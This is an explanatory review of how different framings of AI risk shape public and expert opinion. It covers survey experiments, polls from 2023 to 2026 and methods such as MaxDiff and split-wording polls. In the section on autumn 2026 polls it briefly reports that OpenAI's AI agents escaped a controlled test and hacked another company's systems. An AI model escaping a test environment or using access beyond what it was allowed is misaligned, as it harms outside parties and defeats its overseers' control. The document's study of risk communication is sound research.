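# How Different Framings of AI Risk Change Public and Expert Judgment

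## What is a framing of AI risk, and how is its effect measured?

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk is the possibility that AI systems, or people who use them, will do serious harm. These harms range from a chatbot's wrong answer about a medicine to existential risk, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future. People who warn about AI focus on different dangers and also describe the same danger in different ways.

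A framing is a way of presenting a danger that stresses some of its features, such as who causes it, how, and who is harmed, over others. It differs from a threat model, which is a specific account of how the harm would come about, including the actor, means, steps and outcome. Two people can hold the same threat model, say a terrorist group that uses a chatbot to design a virus, but frame it differently, with one emphasizing the terrorists and the other the company that released the chatbot without safeguards. Most people will never read a threat model and will instead hear about AI risk from a headline, an advertisement or a politician's remark. Researchers can test how much the choice of description changes their conclusions.

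### The same facts in other words, or different facts

In *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, Brugman (2025) distinguishes two kinds of framing. Equivalence frames present the same information in logically equivalent words, such as saying that two-thirds of voters favor a policy or that one-third do not. An emphasis frame highlights one aspect of an issue, such as the moral rather than the economic consequences of homelessness. The same distinction can be applied to AI risk. "A 5 percent chance of extinction" and "a 95 percent chance of avoiding extinction" are equivalence frames, while a warning about bioweapons and a warning about lost jobs are emphasis frames.

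If readers fear AI more after the 5 percent version than after the 95 percent version, the wording caused the difference. If they fear it more after the bioweapons text than after the jobs text, they may have reacted to the presentation, learned something, or judged that bioweapons are worse. Brugman reports that some critics would stop studying emphasis frames because their effects blend with those of agenda setting (telling people which topics matter) and priming (bringing certain considerations to mind). Defenders reply that politicians and journalists do choose what to stress and seldom limit themselves to logically identical sentences. Equivalence frames can also convey information, since a speaker who chooses to say that two-thirds are in favor reveals something about the speaker's own view. In a 2018 review of political experiments, Brugman and a colleague found that about nine in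 ten of the frames were emphasis frames.

One recent experiment on AI comes close to containing both kinds. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people in the United States one of five reading packets, each seven or eight pages long, and kept 815 responses for analysis. Four packets were neutral explainers, two about large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and two about recommendation systems. For each topic, one version used human-like language and the other did not. The first described how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the second described the mechanisms behind them. The fifth packet had different content, a set of articles on catastrophic risks from AI.

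Human-like wording made little difference. When the researchers pooled the data for the two technologies, the evidence favored no meaningful effect on twelve of thirteen outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. After reading the danger packet, participants had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing than before. Content seems to matter more than phrasing here, though the researchers tested the danger packet less rigorously, comparing readers' answers only with their own earlier answers and not with another group's.

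Political framing generally has real but bounded effects. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2022) pooled 138 experiments and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions and negligible effects on behavior. Effects were small in more realistic studies where people saw competing frames. These findings are evidence against the claim that a single well-chosen description of AI risk transforms public opinion.

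### Five framings of AI risk

Warnings about the largest dangers tend to use one of four framings, all of which compete for attention with warnings about more immediate harms. The sample messages below are illustrative and don't come from any study.

| Framing | The danger | Sample message |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue machine | An AI system pursues its own ends and people can no longer control it | "Companies are building machines smarter than we are, and nobody knows how to stop one that will not obey." |
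| Misused tool | People use AI to do harm, for example with weapons, cyberattacks or fraud | "With AI's help, a few terrorists could make a virus that once took a state laboratory." |
| Benevolent overreach | AI takes decisions away from people in the belief, its own or its makers', that this is good for them | "A well-meaning AI could end up running our lives, including the choices we would rather get wrong ourselves." |
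| Concentration of power | AI lets a company, a government or a small group dominate everyone else | "Whoever owns the most powerful AI will not need workers, soldiers or voters to stay in charge." |
| Near harm | Harm is already visible or expected soon, such as lost jobs, biased decisions or harm to children | "AI is already replacing young workers and giving teenagers dangerous advice." |

These framings overlap. A dictator who uses AI to hunt dissidents fits both the misused-tool and the concentration-of-power framing, and a system that overrides people for their own good has in some sense escaped their control, even if nobody would call it hostile. The framings differ most clearly in who gets the blame: a human under misuse and concentration of power, the machine under the rogue-machine framing, and perhaps no one under benevolent overreach. A reader can also accept a near-harm message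 without believing anything new about AI, whereas a rogue-machine message makes little sense to someone who doubts that a machine can have goals. An experiment that compares two of these messages therefore usually varies several things at once.

### What a framing might change

The most obvious outcome to measure is perceived risk, which has at least three parts. Capability is whether AI could do something harmful, likelihood is whether it will happen, and impact is how bad it would be. Hou and colleagues asked people whether they agreed that humans may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI, which mostly measures beliefs about capability. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, which measures beliefs about likelihood.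 Someone can accept that AI could help design a virus, doubt that anybody will use it that way, and still agree that the result would be terrible. A general question such as "How worried are you about AI?" combines all three parts, so a researcher who finds that worry rose cannot tell which belief changed.

Experts' answers also depend on whether they are asked to pick their top concerns or to rate severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a structured survey of specialists, with 272 experts and 24 risks. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth when the experts chose their top three concerns and twentieth when they rated severity. Part of that gap may arise because experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise but chose their top concerns from the whole list.

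The other outcomes need shorter definitions:

- Trust is confidence in another party's reliability, integrity or competence. The party may be an AI system, the company that built it, the government that regulates it or the person giving the warning.
- Policy support is agreement with a specific measure, such as a licensing law.
- Dismissiveness means rejecting a warning as implausible, exaggerated or self-serving without engaging with its argument. It is not the same as low perceived risk, since a reader can weigh an argument carefully and still turn it down.
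- Salience is how highly people rank an issue among the problems they care about. A voter may find AI frightening and still put it far below the price of food.
- Action is something a person does, such as signing a petition, giving money or writing to a legislator.

Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) stress in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. A framing that changes one may therefore not change the others. Using a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies of attitudes to AI, they also found that the vast majority of questions in public opinion surveys concern what people think. There is less evidence on feelings and behavior, and Amsalem and Zoizner found that framing had its weakest effect on behavior.

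### The randomized survey experiment

Even experienced campaigners may need to test messages to find the best one. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study in which political professionals and members of the public predicted the effectiveness of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues. The professionals did no better than the laypeople.

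The standard test is the survey experiment. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups. A control group reads nothing or a text on an unrelated subject, and every other group reads one framing. Everyone then answers the same questions, and the researchers compare the groups' average answers. Because assignment is random, the groups should differ in age, politics or earlier fear of AI only by chance, so any difference in answers too large to be chance is due to the texts. Without a control group, researchers can tell that one framing produced more concern than another, but not whether either of them raised it. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports two such experiments from May 2024, with 1,862 and 1,819 respondents, two control groups and four treatment groups. Researchers in Zurich have run experiments of this type with headlines about AI.

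An invented example shows how to read the result. Suppose 500 people read a rogue-machine message and 500 read about gardening. All of them then rate their concern about AI from 1 to 5. The readers of the message average 3.5, the control group averages 3.2, and in both groups the standard deviation, the typical spread of answers around the average, is 1.2. The standardized effect is

(3.5 − 3.2) ÷ 1.2 = 0.25 standard deviations.

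An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is conventionally considered small, and 0.5 medium. Expressing the difference in standard deviations lets a researcher compare this result with one from a seven-point scale or a 100-point thermometer. The standard error of the difference is √(1.2²/500 + 1.2²/500), or about 0.076, so the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.15 to 0.45 points on the original scale, or 0.13 to 0.37 standard deviations. The average difference also doesn't show how many readers changed their answers. Three in ten may have gone up a full point while the rest stayed where they were.

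Randomization identifies the effect of the whole text, not of any one part. *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* compared a message from Donald Trump, which expressed pride in the vaccines, with one from the physician Tom Frieden, which set out five facts. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the speaker from that of the content, because both changed together. Comparisons of AI warnings have the same problem when the texts differ in length, tone or speaker. One remedy is to use many versions of each message. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, a language model varied the wording slightly for each respondent while keeping the basic content and tone constant.

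Excluding participants after random assignment can also make the groups less comparable. Hou and colleagues dropped anyone who scored below seven out of nine on a reading test taken after the texts. That left 175 of the 200 people who read the text describing language models in human-like terms, and 162 of the 200 who read the plain one. The difference is modest, but it means the study compares the careful readers in each group rather than everyone who was randomly assigned.

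### Designs that show less

A before-and-after test asks people the same questions before and after they receive a message. Kestin and Soares ran one at a public talk that Soares gave at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote a book on AI and extinction. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of existential risk rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this overstates the change because people chose among seven ranges, so the median could only move by a whole range. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of respondents chose the same range both times.

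No control group heard a different talk. The rise may reflect the argument, an hour spent thinking about the subject, or a wish to agree with the speaker, and the design cannot show how much each contributed. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the social pressure and the fact that the audience had chosen to attend.

The danger packet in the experiment by Hou and colleagues has a related weakness. People answered one set of questions about safety testing before reading it and a different set afterwards, always in the same order, so some of their apparent loss of confidence could come from the change in questions. The question about AI's overall effect on society stayed the same, and the evidence of change was far stronger for that question. The comparison of human-like and plain wording avoids this problem because the questions changed in the same way for both groups.

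A split-wording poll gives one version of a question to a random half of the sample and another version to the other half. Comparing separate polls is a poor substitute. The Harvard audience's starting median was 50 percent, while the median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5 percent. But Kestin and Soares had added an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and the two surveys also differed in date, answer format and audience. If a random half of the Harvard audience had answered without that instruction, the difference between the halves would have shown how much it contributed. Even then, a difference need not mean that anyone's opinion changed, because the two halves may simply have answered different questions.

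MaxDiff, also known as best-worst scaling, ranks messages against each other. *Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* (2025) describes it as a measure of relative preference: respondents see a few items from a larger pool, typically three to six at a time, and pick the best and the worst. The method is efficient. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) points out that a single answer about four items settles five of the six possible pairs, leaving open only the order of the two in the middle. The simplest score is

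(times chosen best − times chosen worst) ÷ times shown,

which runs from −1 to 1. According to *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017), this plain count gives results similar to those of more sophisticated statistical models. Researchers have used MaxDiff to rank 18 messages about AI.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 400 people each see the same four messages once and choose the most and least compelling.

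| Message | Best | Worst | Shown | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near harm | 180 | 60 | 400 | 0.30 |
| Misused tool | 120 | 80 | 400 | 0.10 |
| Concentration of power | 70 | 100 | 400 | −0.075 |
| Rogue machine | 30 | 160 | 400 | −0.325 |

The scores add up to zero, as they always do when every message appears equally often, because each answer includes one "best" and one "worst". Some message has to come last, however good the set is. Suppose a separate randomized experiment measures support for an AI safety law on a 1 to 5 scale, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The control group averages 3.0, and readers of the rogue-machine message, which came last in the MaxDiff ranking, average 3.2. That message has raised support by 0.17 standard deviations. The MaxDiff table would be the same if the message had left support at 3.0 or lowered it.

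*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that finding a message compelling and changing one's mind often go together, but that making people think better of a message does not necessarily change their attitudes.

In a focus-group dial test, participants turn a handheld dial up or down while they watch a speech or an advertisement, and software plots the group's average reaction second by second. A campaign can use the plot to see which phrase the group reacted badly to. But the group is small and not a random sample, and the dial records reactions rather than beliefs. People may turn the dial down at a frightening passage because it is unpleasant to hear, even if it convinces them.

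### What can distort a result

A researcher who tests five framings on six outcomes makes thirty comparisons with the control group. At the usual threshold, each comparison has a 5 percent chance of looking significant when the framing has no effect. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 percent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a result here would need a p-value below about 0.0017. This correction also makes the study more likely to miss small effects that do exist.

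Such a correction works only if the reader knows how many tests the researcher ran. Researchers can make this clear by preregistering the study, which means publicly recording the hypotheses, outcomes and planned analysis before collecting data. Preregistration also guards against p-hacking, which is trying different analyses until one looks significant. Researchers may also publish their successful studies and leave the failed ones unpublished. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by analyzing one testing platform's complete archive of 146 advertising experiments, which covered 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents.

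Some people give the answer they think the researcher wants. A control group does not fully solve this, because people who have just read a warning about AI can guess the study's purpose more easily than people in a control group who read about gardening. Anonymity helps, and so does measuring action, because signing a real petition takes a little more effort than ticking "agree".

A ceiling effect occurs when people start so near the top of a scale that they have little room to rise. Before the Harvard talk, 93 percent of the matched respondents already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so the talk could have added at most seven points. Afterwards, 96 percent agreed. The share who agreed strongly had more room to grow, and rose from 73 to 85 percent. In a 2023 national poll, 70 percent of US voters agreed with the same statement. The talk might have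 produced a much larger change in a more typical audience, or none.

Effects may also fade. A survey experiment that asks its questions minutes after the text measures a first reaction. To measure what remains, researchers use a panel design, questioning the same people again days or weeks later. *Systematic mapping of climate and environmental framing experiments* included this among the features it tracked across 121 studies. Other effects may take longer than one session to appear. Hou and colleagues found almost nothing from one sitting with human-like language, but they leave open that years of reading about machines that "think" could have an effect.

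## Which AI dangers worry people before they see any message?

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans were telling pollsters that AI worried them, and the recent news had been alarming. OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Leaders of major AI companies had called for slower development. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,277 adults in which 69 percent had followed the news of those calls. Many people who take part in framing studies now are therefore already worried about AI and aware of this news before they read any message.

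### The polls of autumn 2026

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on September 30, asked adults how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Of those polled, 38 percent were very concerned, 35 percent somewhat concerned, 14 percent not so concerned and 11 percent not concerned at all. Asked to choose between two sources of harm to humanity, 52 percent worried more about people who use AI, 33 percent worried more about autonomous AI agents, and most of the rest had no opinion.

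The misused-tool danger leads the rogue-machine danger by 19 points. But a forced choice, like a MaxDiff ranking, shows only which worry is greater. In *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll CBS News published the same month, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The 33 percent who chose the rogue-machine danger is therefore a poor measure of how many people fear autonomous AI.

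The news site Politico commissioned a poll of 2,064 adults, conducted on September 13–15, about how large they thought the risk was rather than how concerned they were. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate, so 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk. About half thought that AI leaders who issue such warnings believe them, while 26 percent considered the warnings marketing. So roughly a quarter of the public already has a reason to dismiss a warning, at least when it comes from the industry.

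Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports on a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC that asked about the pace of AI development. In the poll, 64 percent of respondents said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent said it was developing at about the right speed, and 8 percent said too slowly. The question didn't mention a specific danger, so people afraid of losing their jobs and people afraid of extinction could give the same answer. When the pollsters named specific aims, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers.

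Many people also worry about near-term harms. For its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults in June and July what effect AI would have over ten years in several areas of life. Sixty-nine percent expected a negative effect on privacy and data security, 61 percent on children's safety online, and 58 percent on jobs. But in the center's previous survey, in February and March, 57 percent expected AI to help medical research.

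### Sixteen dangers, rated by the same people

In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 people in the United States to rate the same sixteen concerns about AI, which avoided the problems of comparing separate polls. *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports that the researchers collected common worries from the internet and recruited participants through an online platform. Each participant saw the concerns one at a time, in random order, and rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned").

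The table gives the resulting order. The matches to the five framings are approximate and did not form part of the study.

| Rank | Concern | Nearest framing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation, including deepfakes | Misused tool |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation of individuals | Misused tool |
| 3 | Authoritarian control | Misused tool, concentration of power |
| 4 | Loss of jobs | Near harm |
| 5 | Concentration of power | Concentration of power |
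| 6 | Autonomous weapons | Misused tool |
| 7 | Ceding more and more control to AI | Benevolent overreach |
| 8 | Ideological bias | Near harm |
| 9 | Plagiarism of human work | Near harm |
| 10 | Bias and discrimination | Near harm |
| 11 | Inequality | Near harm, concentration of power |
| 12 | Secret use of AI, as in school essays | Near harm |
| 13 | Superintelligence | Rogue machine |
| 14 | Low-quality AI content | Near harm |
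| 15 | Relationships with AI | Near harm |
| 16 | Suffering of AI systems | None |

People worried most about what other people would do with AI. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans in every domain, ranked thirteenth, well behind authoritarian control and also behind plagiarism. A YouGov survey about technology in general had similar results. In that survey, 84 percent were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 76 percent about government surveillance, and 41 percent that a technology would end the human race.

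Even the concern in thirteenth place averaged above 2, the point on the scale labeled "somewhat concerned", as did every other concern except AI suffering. Some of the gap may come from the definitions, which were not equally alarming. Participants read that superintelligence was a "hypothetical scenario" that could "potentially" harm humanity, while the definition of authoritarian control described suppressing freedoms "on a massive scale". Ceding control also matches benevolent overreach only loosely, because its definition covers a gradual loss of human agency but doesn't mention any belief that the change is good for people.

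How firm is the order? Travis M. treats the top three as clearly ahead of the bottom twelve because their 95 percent confidence intervals do not overlap, and advises caution about neighbors whose intervals do. This is a strict test when the same people rate every item. Any two ratings had an average correlation of 0.48, so if their spreads are similar, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

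√(2 × (1 − 0.48)) ≈ 1.02

times the standard error of one average. A gap of about 2 standard errors would then be significant, but two intervals stop overlapping only at a gap of about 3.9. Parts of the middle of the table may be better ordered than the overlapping intervals suggest.

People who worried about one danger tended to worry about the others, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Much of the concern people report about superintelligence or job losses is therefore a general unease about AI. Women and people who described themselves as spiritual were slightly more concerned, but all the demographic traits together, including politics and self-rated knowledge of AI, accounted for only 8 percent of the variation in overall concern.

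### Worried when asked

People can give a danger the highest rating in a survey without thinking about it in daily life. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, looked for this difference in April 2023 by asking 2,444 US adults in an online poll how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. After adjusting the results to match the population, it estimated that 72 percent worried only a little or not at all. Earlier that month, nearly half of respondents to a YouGov poll had said they were concerned about AI ending the human race.

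The gap was still there three years later. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026. Of these voters, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. Since 25 percent thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, only about 2 percent held both views. This means that roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction ranked AI in their top two, compared with 6 percent of all voters. Expecting extinction seems to have made hardly any difference to how high people ranked the issue.

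The title goes too far, since a voter who ranks AI third, after prices and health care, still cares about it. But the poll is strong evidence that the risk people see in AI can be almost unrelated to the priority they give it.

Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. Several results are consistent with this. In the Clearer Thinking study, 55 percent were highly concerned about AI's effect on society and 35 percent about its effect on their own lives. YouGov (2026) polled 1,099 adult citizens in spring 2026 and found that 46 percent expected AI to affect society negatively, while 28 percent expected it to affect them negatively. Rethink Priorities found that daily worry correlated more strongly with expecting AI to do more harm than good than with expecting extinction, although this correlation cannot show which belief produces the worry.

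The Annenberg Public Policy Center has better evidence because it interviewed the same 1,241 people in both of its surveys. Between early spring and summer, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent. The share expecting AI to be bad for the country went from 42 to just under 40 percent, a change well within the margin of error. Proximity may be only part of the reason opposition to data centers grew, since they had also become a campaign issue by then.

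AI also looks like a smaller concern when people compare it with other catastrophes. When Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42 percent chose nuclear war and 4 percent chose AI. AI could have been many people's second choice, which this question didn't record. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) let people name up to three causes, and nuclear war still led with 55 percent.

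### How far has concern moved?

In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 46 percent of respondents were concerned about AI ending the human race. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 73 percent were concerned about AI systems that "could potentially" threaten survival. Quinnipiac's wording describes something easier to be concerned about, so the two polls don't show that concern rose by 27 points.

Wording alone can produce gaps this large. In a spring 2023 YouGov poll that set no time limit, 44 percent of people thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. Rethink Priorities, which set time limits and used a different answer scale, found that 22 percent thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years, and only 9 percent within 10. The description of AI may matter as well. A Monmouth University poll in January 2023 introduced AI as "computers that can think for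 themselves", and 9 percent expected more good than harm. In the Rethink Priorities poll, which omitted that phrase and offered more answer options, 48 percent did.

Polls can be compared fairly only if they ask the same question. YouGov (2023) repeated its question that November and found 43 percent of respondents concerned. The figure was 36 percent by late 2024, according to the marketing publication MarketingProfs. A later YouGov survey found that concern had risen again since March 2025. The table lists these polls with others on the same danger.

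| Date | Pollster and sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov, 20,810 adults | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities, 2,444 adults | Likelihood of extinction from AI within 10 and 50 years | 9% and 22% at least moderately likely |
| November 2023 | YouGov, 1,989 adults | Same as YouGov, April 2023 | 43% |
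| Nov.–Dec. 2024 | YouGov, 1,110 adults, in MarketingProfs | Same as YouGov, April 2023 | 36% |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument, 3,008 voters, in Jain | Likelihood of extinction from AI | 27% likely |
| September 2026 | Politico, 2,064 adults, in The Express Tribune | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University, national poll of adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

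Only the three YouGov rows form a series, and they show a decline. The later increase differed by political group. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026 among liberals, but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 percent.

Answers to other repeated questions show mixed trends. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points in the year to March 2026, to 55 percent. Quinnipiac, which also ran the March poll, found 53 percent in September, so the summer's news did not push the share higher. When YouGov asked people to tick words for their feelings about AI, 47 percent chose "concerned" in both March 2025 and March 2026. Pew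 Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who hold that view at 63 percent in February, almost the same as the 64 percent in October, though Pew offered a "not sure" option that 16 percent took.

Few data exist from before 2023, and Our World in Data, a research website, notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare. One exception is a British series by YouGov (2023), which after six years of tracking recorded a sudden 10-point increase in 2023 in the share of people who saw AI as a top threat to human survival. The evidence suggests that concern jumped in 2023, dipped by late 2024 and has risen again since, mostly on the left in the United States.

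### What the starting point does to a test

In 2023, most readers knew about rogue machines from films, but by late 2026 they may have read about them in the news. The same message about rogue machines could work better now because it sounds less far-fetched, or worse because it tells people nothing new, and an old experiment cannot show which. However, people do not feel better informed about AI. In Quinnipiac's trend data (2026), 47 percent thought they knew a great deal or a good amount about it in April 2025, compared with 45 percent in March 2026.

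Because of the ceiling effect, messages have much more room to raise some measures of concern than others. A message that persuaded everyone would add 27 points to the share of adults who are concerned about human survival, 62 points to the share who are very concerned, and 94 points to the share of voters who put AI in their top two issues. An experiment that measures only whether people are concerned could therefore miss most of a good message's effect.

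Groups also differ in how much room they have to become more concerned. When Clearer Thinking ran its study in October 2025, politics did not predict overall concern, and Travis M. wrote that the issue had not become politicized "yet". Eleven months later, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). If a message raises concern more among Republicans than among Democrats, the reason might simply be that fewer Republicans were already worried.

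Clearer Thinking also ran a small experiment on this kind of audience. A random half of the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each danger, while the others also read a longer description with examples, such as scammers who clone a child's voice to ask a parent for money. Average concern was 0.14 points higher with the longer text, on a scale from 0 to 4, but the difference was not statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that the extra detail made no difference and suggests that people may already have had stable views or been too concerned to move much further. But with 200 people in one group and 203 in the other, the standard error is about 0.1 standard deviations, so an effect had to reach about 0.2 standard deviations to be significant, and many real framing effects are smaller than that. A large effect of vivid detail is therefore unlikely, but the experiment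 can't rule out a small one.

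## Do warnings about AI escaping human control raise concern or invite dismissal?

Some critics expect readers to dismiss warnings that AI will escape human control as science fiction, while others expect readers to believe them and stop caring about the harms AI already causes. Experiments give little support to the second prediction, since readers become slightly more worried about catastrophe and stay about as worried about everything else. There is less evidence about dismissal because hardly any studies have measured it.

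### The distraction hypothesis

The distraction hypothesis holds that talk of extinction draws concern away from present harms. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie argue in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* that a focus on extinction in the distant future may keep society from dealing with the disruption AI causes now. The argument depends on attention being limited, so that more for one danger leaves less for another. This is plausible for a newspaper with limited front-page space or a legislature with limited time, but less obvious for a single reader, who can worry about both extinction and job losses.

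Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis on individual readers. They ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody could take part twice. Three groups saw five headlines with short lead texts, each group on a different topic: existential threats, immediate harms or AI's benefits. A control group saw none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

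Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the February study, they rated AI's capability to cause each outcome. In May they rated each outcome's likelihood within ten years and its impact, and in June they rated capability, likelihood and impact. The table gives the published effects of the existential headlines. The last column gives the results after correction for the number of tests, since the three studies had 69 preregistered hypotheses in total.

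| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
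| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines raised concern about existential harm. If answers on the five-point scale had a standard deviation between 1 and 1.2, as they often do, the effects of 0.25 and 0.28 equal roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, which is small. The effect of 0.31 on the ten-point scale is smaller relative to its scale, covering about 3 percent of the scale's length compared with about 6 percent for 0.25 on the five-point scale. It was also not statistically significant after the correction.

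It is less clear what the readers came to believe. The capability question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a harm, so a higher rating could mean that readers now expected a catastrophe or only thought one possible. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem after the first study and added separate questions on likelihood and impact. But the effects they report for existential harm all concern capability, so the finding that existential warnings work rests on the vaguest of the three questions.

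### Did present harms lose out?

The existential headlines raised ratings of immediate harm in six of the seven estimates, whereas the distraction hypothesis, if true of individuals, predicts that they would lower them. Only one of those increases, the February result for capability, stayed significant after correction, so the safest reading is that the headlines left concern about present harms unchanged or raised it slightly. A small rise would fit Clearer Thinking's survey, which found that people who worry about one AI danger tend to worry about the others.

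The exception is that the perceived impact of immediate harm fell by 0.42 in May. This is the only result that gives the hypothesis any support, and after correction it narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. A contrast effect could explain it, since biased hiring software may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. In the same study, the existential headlines seemed to make immediate harms look more likely, although that result was much weaker after correction.

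The June study did not reproduce the fall. Its published effect and p-value imply a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.18 to +0.40, which is consistent with a small fall but excludes one of 0.42. The simple average of the two studies' effects is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance.

The two studies differed, though. Half the May participants were British, while all the June participants were American. In May each person rated one randomly chosen statement per type of outcome, while in June each person rated every statement. The May result may have been a fluke, or it may hold only in Britain or only for some statements. Repeating the experiment in Britain would help settle this.

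Participants also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, even when they had just read five headlines about existential threats. Yet they rated the impact of the two about equally, although someone who took extinction literally should rate its impact far above that of misinformation. Perhaps both ratings were too close to the top of the scale to differ much, or many participants did not really picture the outcome they were rating.

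In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones. The word "automatically" matters because one sitting with five headlines cannot show the effects of years of coverage or how institutions behave. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result as evidence that existential warnings do not simply distract individuals, but leaves open whether they affect funding, regulation and which experts are heard. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented social and environmental harms.

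AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* describes a possible case of institutional distraction. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules that large American AI companies had designed. A few months later, according to AlgorithmWatch, she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. This sequence is suggestive, but industry lobbying or worries about competitiveness could have led to the same retreat without any talk of extinction. Testing whether extinction warnings distract institutions would require records of budgets, hearings and enforcement over time, which a survey experiment cannot supply.

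### What readers say before and after a warning

Other studies, with weaker designs, also find more concern after a warning. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes a study that Alexia Georgiadis ran for the Observatory, which works to make the public aware of existential risks. She surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults in ten groups of 50. Each group answered questions before and after reading or watching one news article or video, such as a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's fear that AI could end humanity or a short explainer from the news site Vox.

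Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 percent before the item to 20.3 percent after it. Georgiadis also asked them to list the three events most likely to cause extinction. According to Rethink Priorities, about 7 percent of the Americans and 11 percent of the Dutch included AI at first. After the item, an average of 40 percent of participants added AI to their list or moved it up, with results ranging from 26 to 64 percent across surveys.

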